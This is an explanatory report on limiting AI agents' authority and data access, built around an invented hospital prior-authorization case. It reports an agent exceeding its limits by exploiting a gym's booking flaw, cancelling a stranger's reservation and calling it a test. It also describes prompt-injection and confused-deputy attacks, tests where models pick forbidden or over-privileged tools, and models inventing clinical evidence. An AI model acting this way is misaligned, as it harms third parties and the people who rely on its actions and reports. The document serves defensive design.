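# Limits on authority, source tracing, uncertainty reporting and data access in AI assistants

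## The four requirements and the systems they apply to

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person. Organisations now let assistants read confidential records, and people act on the answers. Some assistants also send messages, change bookings or file forms in systems that belong to someone else. An assistant that chooses and takes actions itself is called an agent. Anyone who builds or buys an assistant can set four requirements for it. It should act only within set limits on its authority, and stop when a step needs human judgment. People should be able to trace its outputs to their sources. It should say when evidence is missing or confidence is low. It should have access only to the data and tools the task needs.

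### How an assistant works

A language model takes in text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text, and repeats until the output is complete. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. Those tasks are done by ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, uses the word for the layer that handles planning, tool use and output checking, and that coordinates the models when there is more than one.

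The harness controls what the model receives. At each step, it assembles an input containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. It often also fetches documents or records and adds them to the input before the model answers, which is called retrieval. The model can draw its answer from the retrieved material, from what it learned in training or from both, and the wording may not show which.

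An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that make outside software read, write, send or run something. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details for the call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model produces the next step from the enlarged input. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another call. The loop lets an agent finish a job of many steps, but it also lets small mistakes grow, because a wrong record fetched at the second step becomes part of the input for all later steps.

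Designers can put a policy enforcement point in this loop, between the model's request and the tool that carries it out. This is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call, whatever the model has written.

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a letter in a patient's file could contain an instruction to forward the whole file to a stranger, and the model might call a tool to send it.

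### An invented case: Ms A's knee MRI

Many American health insurers pay for a scan only if they have approved it beforehand, a process called prior authorization. Insurers use it to make sure that the proposed care is medically necessary. *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant* (2026), about such a tool in Duke University's health system, describes the process as costly, burdensome and a cause of delayed treatment, which makes it an obvious candidate for automation.

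Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that can search records, draft documents and send them. A clerk tells it to send the insurer a request to approve Ms A's knee MRI. On the first pass through the loop, the model calls the search tool, and the harness adds an X-ray report and a doctor's note to the input. On the next pass, the model drafts the request. However, the insurer wants proof that Ms A has already had physiotherapy, and that record is in a system the assistant cannot read.

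Real insurers do ask for this. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Lower Extremity MRI (Foot, Ankle, Knee, Leg or Hip MRI)*, for example, has a rule for patients whose examination shows no positive orthopaedic sign and whose X-ray does not explain the pain. The insurer will accept a scan for them if the pain has persisted through at least four weeks of active treatment, such as physiotherapy, within the last six months. Worsening during treatment also counts, and some children are exempt. Under a rule like this, "has had physiotherapy" would not be enough, because the insurer also needs the dates and duration of treatment. Those are in the missing record, and the assistant cannot reliably work them out from an X-ray.

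### What each requirement is meant to prevent

One bad way for the assistant to carry on from that point is to get the request through by a route the clerk never agreed to, such as marking the scan as urgent so that the physiotherapy question no longer applies. Bounded authority is meant to prevent this. The clerk, or the clerk's hospital, delegates limited authority to the assistant. The scope of that authority is the set of actions, objects, amounts and dates it covers. The assistant stops until a person decides if a step is outside the scope, or is inside it but calls for judgment.

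In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that a user had asked to deal with gym classes. The assistant completed the task by making changes in the booking system that nobody had authorised, reserving classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also took another customer off a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

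Limits on data and tools address a related failure, in which broad access turns a small fault into a large one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions are recorded under a trusted agent's name.

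Authority is what the assistant is permitted to do on somebody's behalf, and access is what it can reach. The gym assistant caused harm because it could change the waiting list but had no permission to. Reducing access narrows the gap between the two but will rarely close it, because a tool that can send the insurer a proper request can also send an improper one.

Source tracing guards against statements and actions that nobody can check. If the draft says that an X-ray showed no clear cause for the pain, the clerk needs to know which X-ray and when it was taken. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent given documents may still draw on the model's internal knowledge, often with no sign of this in the output. They describe the same problem with actions. When one agent plans, another retrieves and a third executes, the logs fragment, which makes it hard to find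 the step that caused a wrong payment.

The remaining risk is confident invention, which the agencies trace to training. Developers typically train models to produce output that resembles material people rated highly, and much less to detect when a question lies beyond what the model knows. In Ms A's case, a model may well write "the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement" with no record behind it, because successful requests contain sentences like that. The hospital would then have made a false statement to an insurer, and the fluent prose would have given the clerk no reason to check it. The requirement to report missing evidence is meant to ensure that the clerk reads "no physiotherapy record found" instead.

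### A requirement that someone can check

A design requirement differs from a hope about how the model will behave because someone can check whether the system meets it. For example, the hospital could build the sending tool so that it rejects any request for a knee MRI with no physiotherapy record attached. A tester can submit a request without the record and see whether the tool rejects it, and the result will be the same tomorrow. The hospital could instead add a line to the assistant's standing instructions telling it never to send a request without the record. That might work nearly every time, but it depends on the model following the instruction. Watching the model behave well once is much weaker evidence than testing the tool because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions.

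A deeper reason not to rely on instructions is that a language model does not separate them from data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent the older attack by marking the typed text as data, which the database engine will then never execute. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software outside the model that constrains what the system can do. In interim advice in August 2026, the centre likewise told organisations not to rely solely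 on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) drew this distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, separating mechanisms that prevent mistakes from mechanisms that protect. They argued that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may still prevent accidents, but has little value as protection. A line in a prompt fits that description fairly well. It is worth writing, but it should not be the only safeguard against a stranger reading a patient's file.

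Limits on authority and data access are easier to check than source tracing and uncertainty reporting. Software can enforce the first two by allowing or blocking each tool call. The other two mostly have to be measured as rates. A program can reject a sentence that has no citation, but a person or another program has to read both the sentence and the cited passage to learn whether the passage supports it. To learn whether "90% confident" is accurate, the hospital has to collect many such answers and count how many were correct. The hospital can set a minimum rate and switch the assistant off when it falls below that minimum, but an acceptable rate does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct or properly sourced.

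Even the yes-or-no checks cannot easily prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that this is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. The tester can show that the sending tool rejects a request with no attachment, but it is far harder to show that no other route to the insurer exists. The six agencies write that gaps in existing evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

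### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers shared by many people, where an airline's booking agent and its boarding agent might use the same system with different permissions. They called an entity that can hold authority in such a system a principal, and treated it as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these principles underlie most of the controls that engineers put around AI assistants.

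Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. For this task, the hospital assistant needs only Ms A's records.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Designers of agents still have trouble with two consequences of this principle. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is hard when a clerk, an assistant and a second agent all act under one account. Second, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier permission, because the authority may have changed since, as it had for the purchasing agent.

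Under fail-safe defaults, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to make the system refuse something it should allow, and a user complains that day, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to make it allow something it should refuse, and perhaps nobody notices in normal use. The case for denying by default looks even stronger for an agent, since no one can list in advance everything a model might try.

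Saltzer and Schroeder called the principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review but may turn out to be fine. Another of the eight principles is that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A system that refuses by default and asks a person about every exception can violate this principle, because people who approve many requests stop reading them.

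### The joint guidance of May 2026

Government agencies have since applied these ideas to agents. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners clearly reflects the 1975 principles. The agencies recommend giving each agent the minimum privileges for its task, and verifying identity and authorisation for each request while the agent runs. By default, agents should "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Developers should require references that show where key parts of a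 response came from, and logs should record which tools the system used and what information it retrieved. The agencies explain why models make things up and advise confirming critical points against several sources, but they say little about how an assistant should report its confidence to the reader. The document consists of recommended practices and invented scenarios, with no figures for how much any practice helps.

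In a recommendation much stricter than the rest, the agencies write that organisations should use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Ms A's request does not qualify because it contains health data, it goes to an outside company, and her scan depends on it. Health privacy law applies whether or not a hospital follows the advice.

Hospitals had passed this limit before the agencies set it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior authorizations, patient check-ins*, MUSC Health in South Carolina was using agents in 2025 to complete 40% of its prior authorizations with no human involvement. The agents took about one minute for work that often took a person about 30. Such tools are spreading, and HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes agents for administrative tasks that run inside the electronic health record,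 built with software from Epic, a large supplier of such systems. Epic's newer checks with insurers do not yet raise Ms A's problem. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) reported in August that they did not yet assemble or submit evidence of medical necessity, but that those were the next steps.

Later official advice has moved partly towards this practice. In August the Australian agency repeated the low-risk rule for individuals, but the UK centre's interim advice of the same month includes measures for higher-risk deployments. Mascellino lists isolated environments, network connections denied by default, short-lived credentials and a means of halting the agent at once. In October two of the American co-authors and the US standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go wrong despite precautions. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response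 Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) groups these under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

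## Turning a request into enforceable limits on action

When the clerk tells the assistant to send Ms A's request, the clerk's authority passes through several stages before anything reaches the insurer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides this route into five layers, each of which is a principal: the person who asks, the organisation that runs the assistant, the agent that plans the work, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools that act.

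### From the clerk to the tool

The clerk is allowed to handle requests only for the orthopaedic clinic's patients. The hospital might also forbid the assistant to mark a request as urgent, even though the clerk can do so by hand. The assistant may therefore do only what both the clerk's authority and the hospital's policy allow. When it starts a sub-agent to search the records, it should give the sub-agent even less authority, with permission to read Ms A's imaging reports and doctors' notes but not to send anything.

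Engineers call this narrowing attenuation. If S₀ is the set of actions the clerk may delegate, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets that later holders receive, the rule is S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …, where ⊇ means "contains". The final tool call then lies within the clerk's authority, however many agents stand in between. Without the rule, a clerk who may not open psychiatric notes could get around that limit by asking an agent that may open them.

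In practice, the chain tends to fail because it loses information. The planning agent leaves out a restriction when it summarises the task for a sub-agent, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the software. The tool can confirm that a genuine hospital agent is calling, but it cannot check whether a clerk asked for this or what limits the clerk set. Surapani and colleagues call the result authority drift, where the permission that takes effect at the tool is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the one the person gave.

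One remedy is a macaroon, a digital token to which any holder can add restrictions, such as a single patient, a time limit or a maximum number of uses. Each new restriction changes the token's cryptographic signature, so later holders cannot remove it. The planning agent can therefore make a more restricted token for its sub-agent without contacting the hospital's central system. This works only if the tool that receives the token can interpret the restrictions, and Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing task purposes and delegation chains.

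A grant also needs to end, either at a preset expiry time or earlier if someone revokes it. Suppose the clerk cancels the task at 10:05 while a sub-agent holds a token valid until 10:15. If the record system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the sub-agent can go on reading for ten minutes. The hospital can prevent this by having the record system check at every call whether the token has been revoked, which slows each call, or it can shorten the delay by issuing tokens that last a minute or two. The problem is worse between organisations, because notice that one company has withdrawn a permission may reach another company's systems late.

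A token can also remain valid after its task is finished, so Surapani and colleagues want authority to expire when the task ends. They also list events that should trigger revocation, including a leaked credential, a change of model, an abnormal pattern of calls and a detected prompt injection. Adding a tool should prompt a new review, because an agent that the hospital approved for reading calendars poses a different risk once somebody connects it to email, even if its code hasn't changed.

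### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The program has permission for what it does, so checking only the program's permissions does not reveal the misuse.

Surapani and colleagues give an office example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the planning agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent holds a valid payment credential and uses it. The payment service correctly identifies the caller but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

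A letter planted in Ms A's file with a request that the assistant forward the whole file would work the same way. The letter's writer has no right to the file, but the assistant can read it and send messages. The system has to establish whose authority this action draws on and whether that person allowed it. Checking the assistant's identity more carefully would not help, since the assistant really is the caller.

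A stricter design, which programmers call the object-capability approach, gives each component only the permissions it is handed for the job, with no general pool to draw from. The component that reads letters would hold a reference to Ms A's letters but no permission to send anything, so text inside a letter could not make it send a message. Surapani and colleagues consider this different in kind from blocking misuse after the fact, but found no agent framework that applies it from the user through to the tool.

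### What "send the request" leaves out

Somebody has to translate the clerk's three-word request into a scope before software can enforce it. For Ms A's scan, the hospital might fill in the parts of that scope as follows.

| Part of the scope | A version that software can check | What the clerk's words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submit a standard prior authorization request | May the assistant mark it urgent, or withdraw an earlier one? |
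| Object | The approved draft for Ms A's knee MRI, with its listed attachments | Which draft, and which records go with it? |
| Recipient | The insurer on Ms A's current registration | Which insurer, if she has two? |
| Amount | One submission | May the assistant resubmit after an error? |
| Period | Until 5 p.m. today | Does the instruction still stand next week, when the physiotherapy record arrives? |

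The clerk probably has an answer to each question but never thought to state it, because people leave out what a colleague would know. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for explicit limits on the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation for one task. An instruction like "summarize and send the report" gives the model a goal, and the model infers the operations.

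For routine work, the hospital can write a template once. The template for prior authorization requests would permit the same action each time and require a physiotherapy record to be attached. The software would fill in the patient and insurer from the registration system. Templates are predictable, but they cover only tasks that somebody foresaw.

Software can also derive the scope from the user's words. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that divides a request into parts and works out a precise permission for each. They warn that the division can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a wider permission than the user meant. If the hospital fixes the scope from the clerk's instruction before the assistant opens any letters, a hostile letter cannot widen it. If the instruction is still ambiguous, the assistant may need to ask the clerk what it means.

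### The gym booking of August 2026

In the Australian gym incident, no layer held such a scope. Andrew, a technology professional, was running an agent on the OpenClaw platform with one of Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the early bookings ran months past the gym's limit and depended on a security flaw the agent had found.

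Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class. Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up, but AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) reports that he asked whether it could improve his position. A person would take the first as an order and the second as a question. The agent cancelled the reservation of the customer at the head of the list, reported that this had been a test and had worked, and told Andrew he was now third.

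The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked whether a customer could book a class and join a waiting list, but not whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. Any member with some technical skill could have cancelled another person's booking by hand. The 1975 term for what the software lacked is complete mediation. The agent found the flaw without anyone asking it to look for one.

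Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether Andrew had to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". If the agent's actions had been denied by default, he would not have needed to list prohibited actions. He would only have needed to let the agent create or cancel his own bookings within the dates the gym offers. Software between the agent and the gym could then have refused the cancellation because the booking was not Andrew's.

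But such software would need to control every route to the gym. An agent with a general tool for making web requests can call any function a website exposes, so giving it a carefully designed booking tool as well protects very little. The Australian Signals Directorate says that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make unsafe actions more likely, and it advises operators of online services to expect agents that find flaws quickly and at scale. Both sides had flaws to fix, but the gym was better placed to protect the other customer because its check would have worked against every agent and every member.

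### One tool call at the enforcement point

Suppose the hospital does have a policy enforcement point, and the model outputs a call to the sending tool. The call names Ms A, the knee MRI, her insurer and two attachments, and sets the "urgent" field to yes.

The enforcement point intercepts the call before the tool runs. It verifies the credential and confirms that the assistant is acting for this clerk on this task. It then compares the permission the call requires, to submit an urgent request for Ms A to that insurer, with the scope. The recipient matches, but the urgent flag does not, and the physiotherapy record is missing from the attachments. The enforcement point refuses the call, records the refusal and returns the reason to the harness, which adds it to the model's input. The model can then propose a different call, which the enforcement point will check in the same way.

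Some systems use one component to decide whether an action is allowed and another to block it if it isn't, so that many tools can share a single set of rules. How to express those rules is a harder choice than whether to separate the components.

#### Tokens issued on a user's behalf

OAuth is the standard that lets people connect one online service to another without handing over a password. The clerk signs in and consents, and an authorization server issues the assistant a token stating what it may do, at which service and for how long. The service checks the token at each call. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes two considerably worse alternatives. People commonly give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. Developers also give agents long-lived keys,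 which work for anyone who finds them.

OAuth's permissions are coarse. For example, "email.send" allows sending email without restricting the recipient, the attachments or the reason. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured detail for a single transaction, so a token could specify Ms A's insurer and one submission. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the context of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, and to narrow it at each step. According to NIST, organisations can implement short-lived, tightly scoped tokens today.

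#### Rules about attributes

Attribute-based access control allows or denies each call based on facts about the caller, the object, the action and the circumstances. The hospital's rule might allow a submission if the clerk works for the clinic treating the patient, the recipient is the insurer on file, and the attachments include every document the insurer requires. One rule then covers thousands of patients, and its result changes when the facts change.

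Its weak point is the source of its facts. The rule is sound if the enforcement point reads the insurer's name from the registration system, but if it relies on a field in which the model has written "purpose: urgent care", the model is supplying the evidence for its own permission. Surapani and colleagues note that a system without trustworthy attributes will either refuse too much or depend on the model it is supposed to govern.

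#### AC4A's resource trees

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework that draws on the way operating systems protect files. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might divide years into months and months into days, so permission for October 2026 includes 15 October. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action such as read, write or create.

When the agent makes a call, AC4A queries the application for the permissions the call needs. It then subtracts the permissions the agent holds for that action, one at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read 15 and 16 October but may read only the 15th, the 16th remains and AC4A refuses the call. Permission to write on the 16th would not help, because AC4A checks each action separately. The same permissions work whether an agent calls a service's programming interface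 or operates its web pages.

Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting and might do so by deleting other events. If the agent has read-only permission, it cannot delete them, however it interprets the request. But AC4A does not ensure that a permitted action is the right one, and an agent with permission to create events can still create one at a bad time. The framework also relies on applications to report correctly what each call touches, which the gym's software failed to do. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the framework with case studies, including a flight-booking task that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. The case studies show that the design can run on real services, but they do not measure how much harm it would prevent in ordinary use.

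#### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that performs the action, and find the same trade-off throughout. A check close to the model can use the clerk's instruction and the steps so far, but an agent may find a way around it. Checks close to the resource are hard to avoid, but often they can identify only whose credential was used. For example, the insurer's server can reject a stranger, but it has no information showing that this clerk never agreed to an urgent request.

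They recommend several layers for this reason. The large cloud providers' systems can already restrict which categories of tool an agent may call, but they do not check whether a particular call serves the task that a particular person delegated.

### Telling the model, or taking the tool away

These controls would be unnecessary if models reliably obeyed a list of permitted tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether three models did. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services for payments, messaging, software development and similar work, then wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool from a domain outside its role. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, while others only implied it. Some claimed special authority. In one, a supposed chief financial officer ordered an analytics agent to override the controls and refund $5,000. The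 rest began with a harmless request that led up to a forbidden one.

Each model was shown 71 to 182 tools at a time and did every task under three conditions. With no guidance, the models chose forbidden tools in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With an instruction that named every permitted tool and prohibited all others, the rate was 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the third condition, software between the model and the registry removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and the rate was zero.

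That zero follows from the design, since a model cannot pick a tool that is not on its list. The software also checks each call in case a model names a tool it was never shown. These limits do not prevent errors within a domain, so an agent with legitimate access to payment tools can still refund the wrong customer.

The other percentages come from tests in which Uppala forced the models to choose a tool on every task, so a model could not decline. In a separate test with free choice, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the written list, Haiku made no call in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in only 13%. Llama had looked the most obedient when forced to choose, yet it was the least likely to stop when it should have. All three models are small, and far stronger ones are now available, so the 37% is a poor guide to what the best current assistants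 would do. The spread between models matters more to a hospital, because it could not assume that an instruction that worked with one model would work with its replacement.

Filtering added little overhead, with a median processing time of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine without a real network. By contrast, Uppala estimates that a written list for 500 tools would take up about 25,000 tokens of every request. Compared with the written list, filtering raised Llama's success on permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, even though the software never blocked a legitimate call.

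#### When every tool is permitted

A different problem arises when an agent may use tools with either narrow or broad permissions, and a narrow one would be enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios to measure how often agents choose the broad tool. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. They also made the narrow tools fail occasionally with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a broad tool within five turns while an adequate narrow one was still untried.

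Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Rates in the healthcare scenarios varied just as widely, from 1.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B.

Even careful models turned to broad tools more often when narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a broad tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This habit is dangerous because a temporary network fault can lead an agent to use administrator powers.

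Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from using over-privileged tools. When Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks, one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request and choosing the weakest adequate tool for a harmless one are apparently separate skills.

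Prompting models to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same level before escalating helped more. It lowered the rates, but it helped less once the narrow tools began to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better than prompting. The researchers first fine-tuned models on worked examples of choosing the weaker tool, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded success with narrow tools and penalised early escalation. The rate fell to 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a version of the 4B model that reasons before acting. Scores on general tests changed little. The largest drop was about three points, on a test of tool use.

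A remaining rate of 19% is far too high for a control that has to hold every time. An enforcement point that checked only whether the agent was allowed to use a tool would also have let through all of these choices, since the agents had permission for all six tools. The hospital therefore has to decide which tools each task needs. If the assistant can send Ms A's request with a tool that submits one form to one insurer, the general email tool should be unavailable while it does so. Training still helps, because a model that proposes fewer bad calls is refused less often, and legitimate work runs more smoothly.

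### Many small actions

A check that examines each call separately doesn't track totals. If a company lets its assistant issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, the assistant could issue a hundred $50 refunds, totaling $5,000, and each would pass. Likewise, if a hospital allows three attachments per request but doesn't limit the number of requests, the assistant could send out a patient's whole record three documents at a time.

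Surapani and colleagues include limits on such accumulation, which they call aggregation bounds, among seven requirements for agent authorisation, and say this is the one existing mechanisms most clearly fail to meet. They are mainly concerned with what an assistant can learn by combining sources. An assistant allowed to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts can work out a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Restricting such inferences is a problem of data access.

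Limits on money and messages are easier to enforce, because software can count both. The enforcement point can keep a running total of refunds per day, submissions per patient or distinct recipients per task, and refuse any call that would exceed the limit. Suppose, though, that an assistant with a $500 limit starts five sub-agents and gives each a limit of $500. This appears to satisfy the rule of shrinking scope, because no sub-agent's limit exceeds its parent's, but together the sub-agents can spend $2,500. For quantities, the rule has to cover the sum of the sub-agents' budgets, so that b₁ + … + b₅ ≤ B, where B is the parent's budget. Alternatively, all the sub-agents' calls must pass through a single shared counter. The counter has to reserve each amount before the action runs, or two simultaneous calls could both spend the last $50.

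Order can matter as much as quantity. Reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be fine, but doing the first and then the second is a leak. Surapani and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to consider the sequence of actions an agent has taken as well as its current call. Counters cannot do this, and they work only where someone has thought to specify what to count.

### Fixing permissions for work nobody can predict

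To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the job needs. That is a reasonable expectation for a payroll program, which does the same thing each month. But people use agents largely because an agent can find steps that the user did not spell out. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed."

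For example, the assistant could not find Ms A's physiotherapy record because nobody had foreseen that it would need access to the physiotherapy system. If the hospital had granted access to every system in advance, the assistant could have found the record, but a hostile letter could also have exposed the data in all the other systems.

One answer is just-in-time access, which grants permissions when the need appears. The assistant starts with an identity and almost no authority. When it finds that it needs treatment dates, it requests permission to read that one record for a few minutes. A rule could grant this automatically if the record belongs to the same patient and the clerk has access to it, and could refer any other request to a person. This handles many cases well, but the rule still has to determine whether an unforeseen step serves the task. Too many referrals would also wear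 people out. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions beforehand, as one way to reduce interruptions.

Researchers have not settled how to compare schemes for turning requests into enforceable limits. Surapani and colleagues argue that a test should count the attacks a scheme prevents, the legitimate actions it refuses, the delay it adds and the burden it puts on users. If a test counted only prevented attacks, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

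NIST's project is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on the concept paper from February to April 2026 and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The center plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, and is considering standards including OAuth. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. The project's second article, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out in October.

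In mid-November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments (SI stands for "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI). The centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis. The first phase covers agents that an organisation runs on its own systems, such as the hospital's assistant. Booth and colleagues may later address agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's agent contacting a gym.

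## Limiting which sensitive data an assistant can read and pass on

A sending tool can confirm that Ms A's request is going to the right insurer and still send her entire medical history with it. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar email that passes the software's checks although its body contains a customer's data from a different task. The hospital therefore has to limit which records the model can read and where their contents can go afterwards.

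### From the search index to the model

Assistants often find records through a search index. To build it, software copies documents out of the hospital's systems, splits them into passages and stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the clerk asks about Ms A's knee, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.

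Access rules easily get lost when documents are copied into an assistant's search index. The record system lists who may open each document, but the index doesn't apply that list unless a developer builds it in. Filling the index requires an account that can read everything, and the quickest way to finish the assistant is to let it search with that same account. Every search then covers psychiatric notes and the records of other clinics' patients, regardless of who is asking.

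This is the confused deputy problem again, but it can happen without an attack. A clerk who asks an innocent question about Ms A's pain may receive a line from her psychiatrist's letter because the line closely matched the question, and the access log will show only the shared account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, which they cannot do when it uses a shared account.

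A permission filter does this for searches. The index stores each passage with the access rule of its original document, each search includes the clerk's identity, and the software drops any passage the clerk isn't allowed to open. It should do so before it picks the best matches, because if it picks the ten closest passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, the clerk may get nothing, even though the eleventh was useful and permitted. The stored rules can also go out of date. If Ms A moved to another clinic this morning and the index last copied the rules overnight, the clerk can still find her records until tonight. A safer design checks the few passages it is about to deliver against the current rules in the record system.

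The hospital could instead give the model everything and instruct it not to disclose the restricted parts. This is much weaker protection than withholding those parts. The model predicts each token from the whole input, so a restricted passage can affect the output unless it is left out. A psychiatrist's letter can influence a draft that never quotes it, for example by making the model play down the physical cause of the pain. A refusal can also leak information, since "I can't discuss her psychiatric treatment" reveals to the clerk that there is some. Hostile text elsewhere in the input may also override the instruction.

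### Three fields out of a whole file

The filter checks whether this clerk may open a record, but not whether this task needs it. The clerk may well have the right to read Ms A's whole physiotherapy file, because clerks also book sessions and handle complaints. The request needs three fields from that file to satisfy the insurer's rule: the date treatment began, the date of the last session, and whether the pain persisted or got worse. The session notes might also mention her divorce or an injury at work.

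A purpose limit restricts data by task as well as by person. The model should receive only the fields that the clerk may read and the task requires. For Ms A's scan, the hospital's list might look like this.

| Source | What the model receives | What the software holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Scan order | Body part, type of scan, reason | Her other orders |
| X-ray report | Date and findings for the knee | Reports on other parts of the body |
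| Doctor's note | Knee examination, duration of pain | Mental health, family history, unrelated medication |
| Physiotherapy record | Start date, last session, outcome | Session notes |
| Registration system | Nothing | Name, address, date of birth, insurance number |

In the last row, the model can write "the patient" throughout, and ordinary software can then add the name and insurance number to the form so that the insurer can identify the patient.

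Removing fields, or redaction, is simple when a database stores each one separately. The doctor's note is harder to redact because it is prose, and one sentence may cover both the knee and an antidepressant. A separate model with no tools could extract the knee findings into a fixed form, but it will sometimes let through too much or drop a detail the insurer wanted. Somebody also has to update the list whenever the insurer changes its rule. Many American hospitals must already do some of this work because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, limits many uses and disclosures to the minimum necessary.

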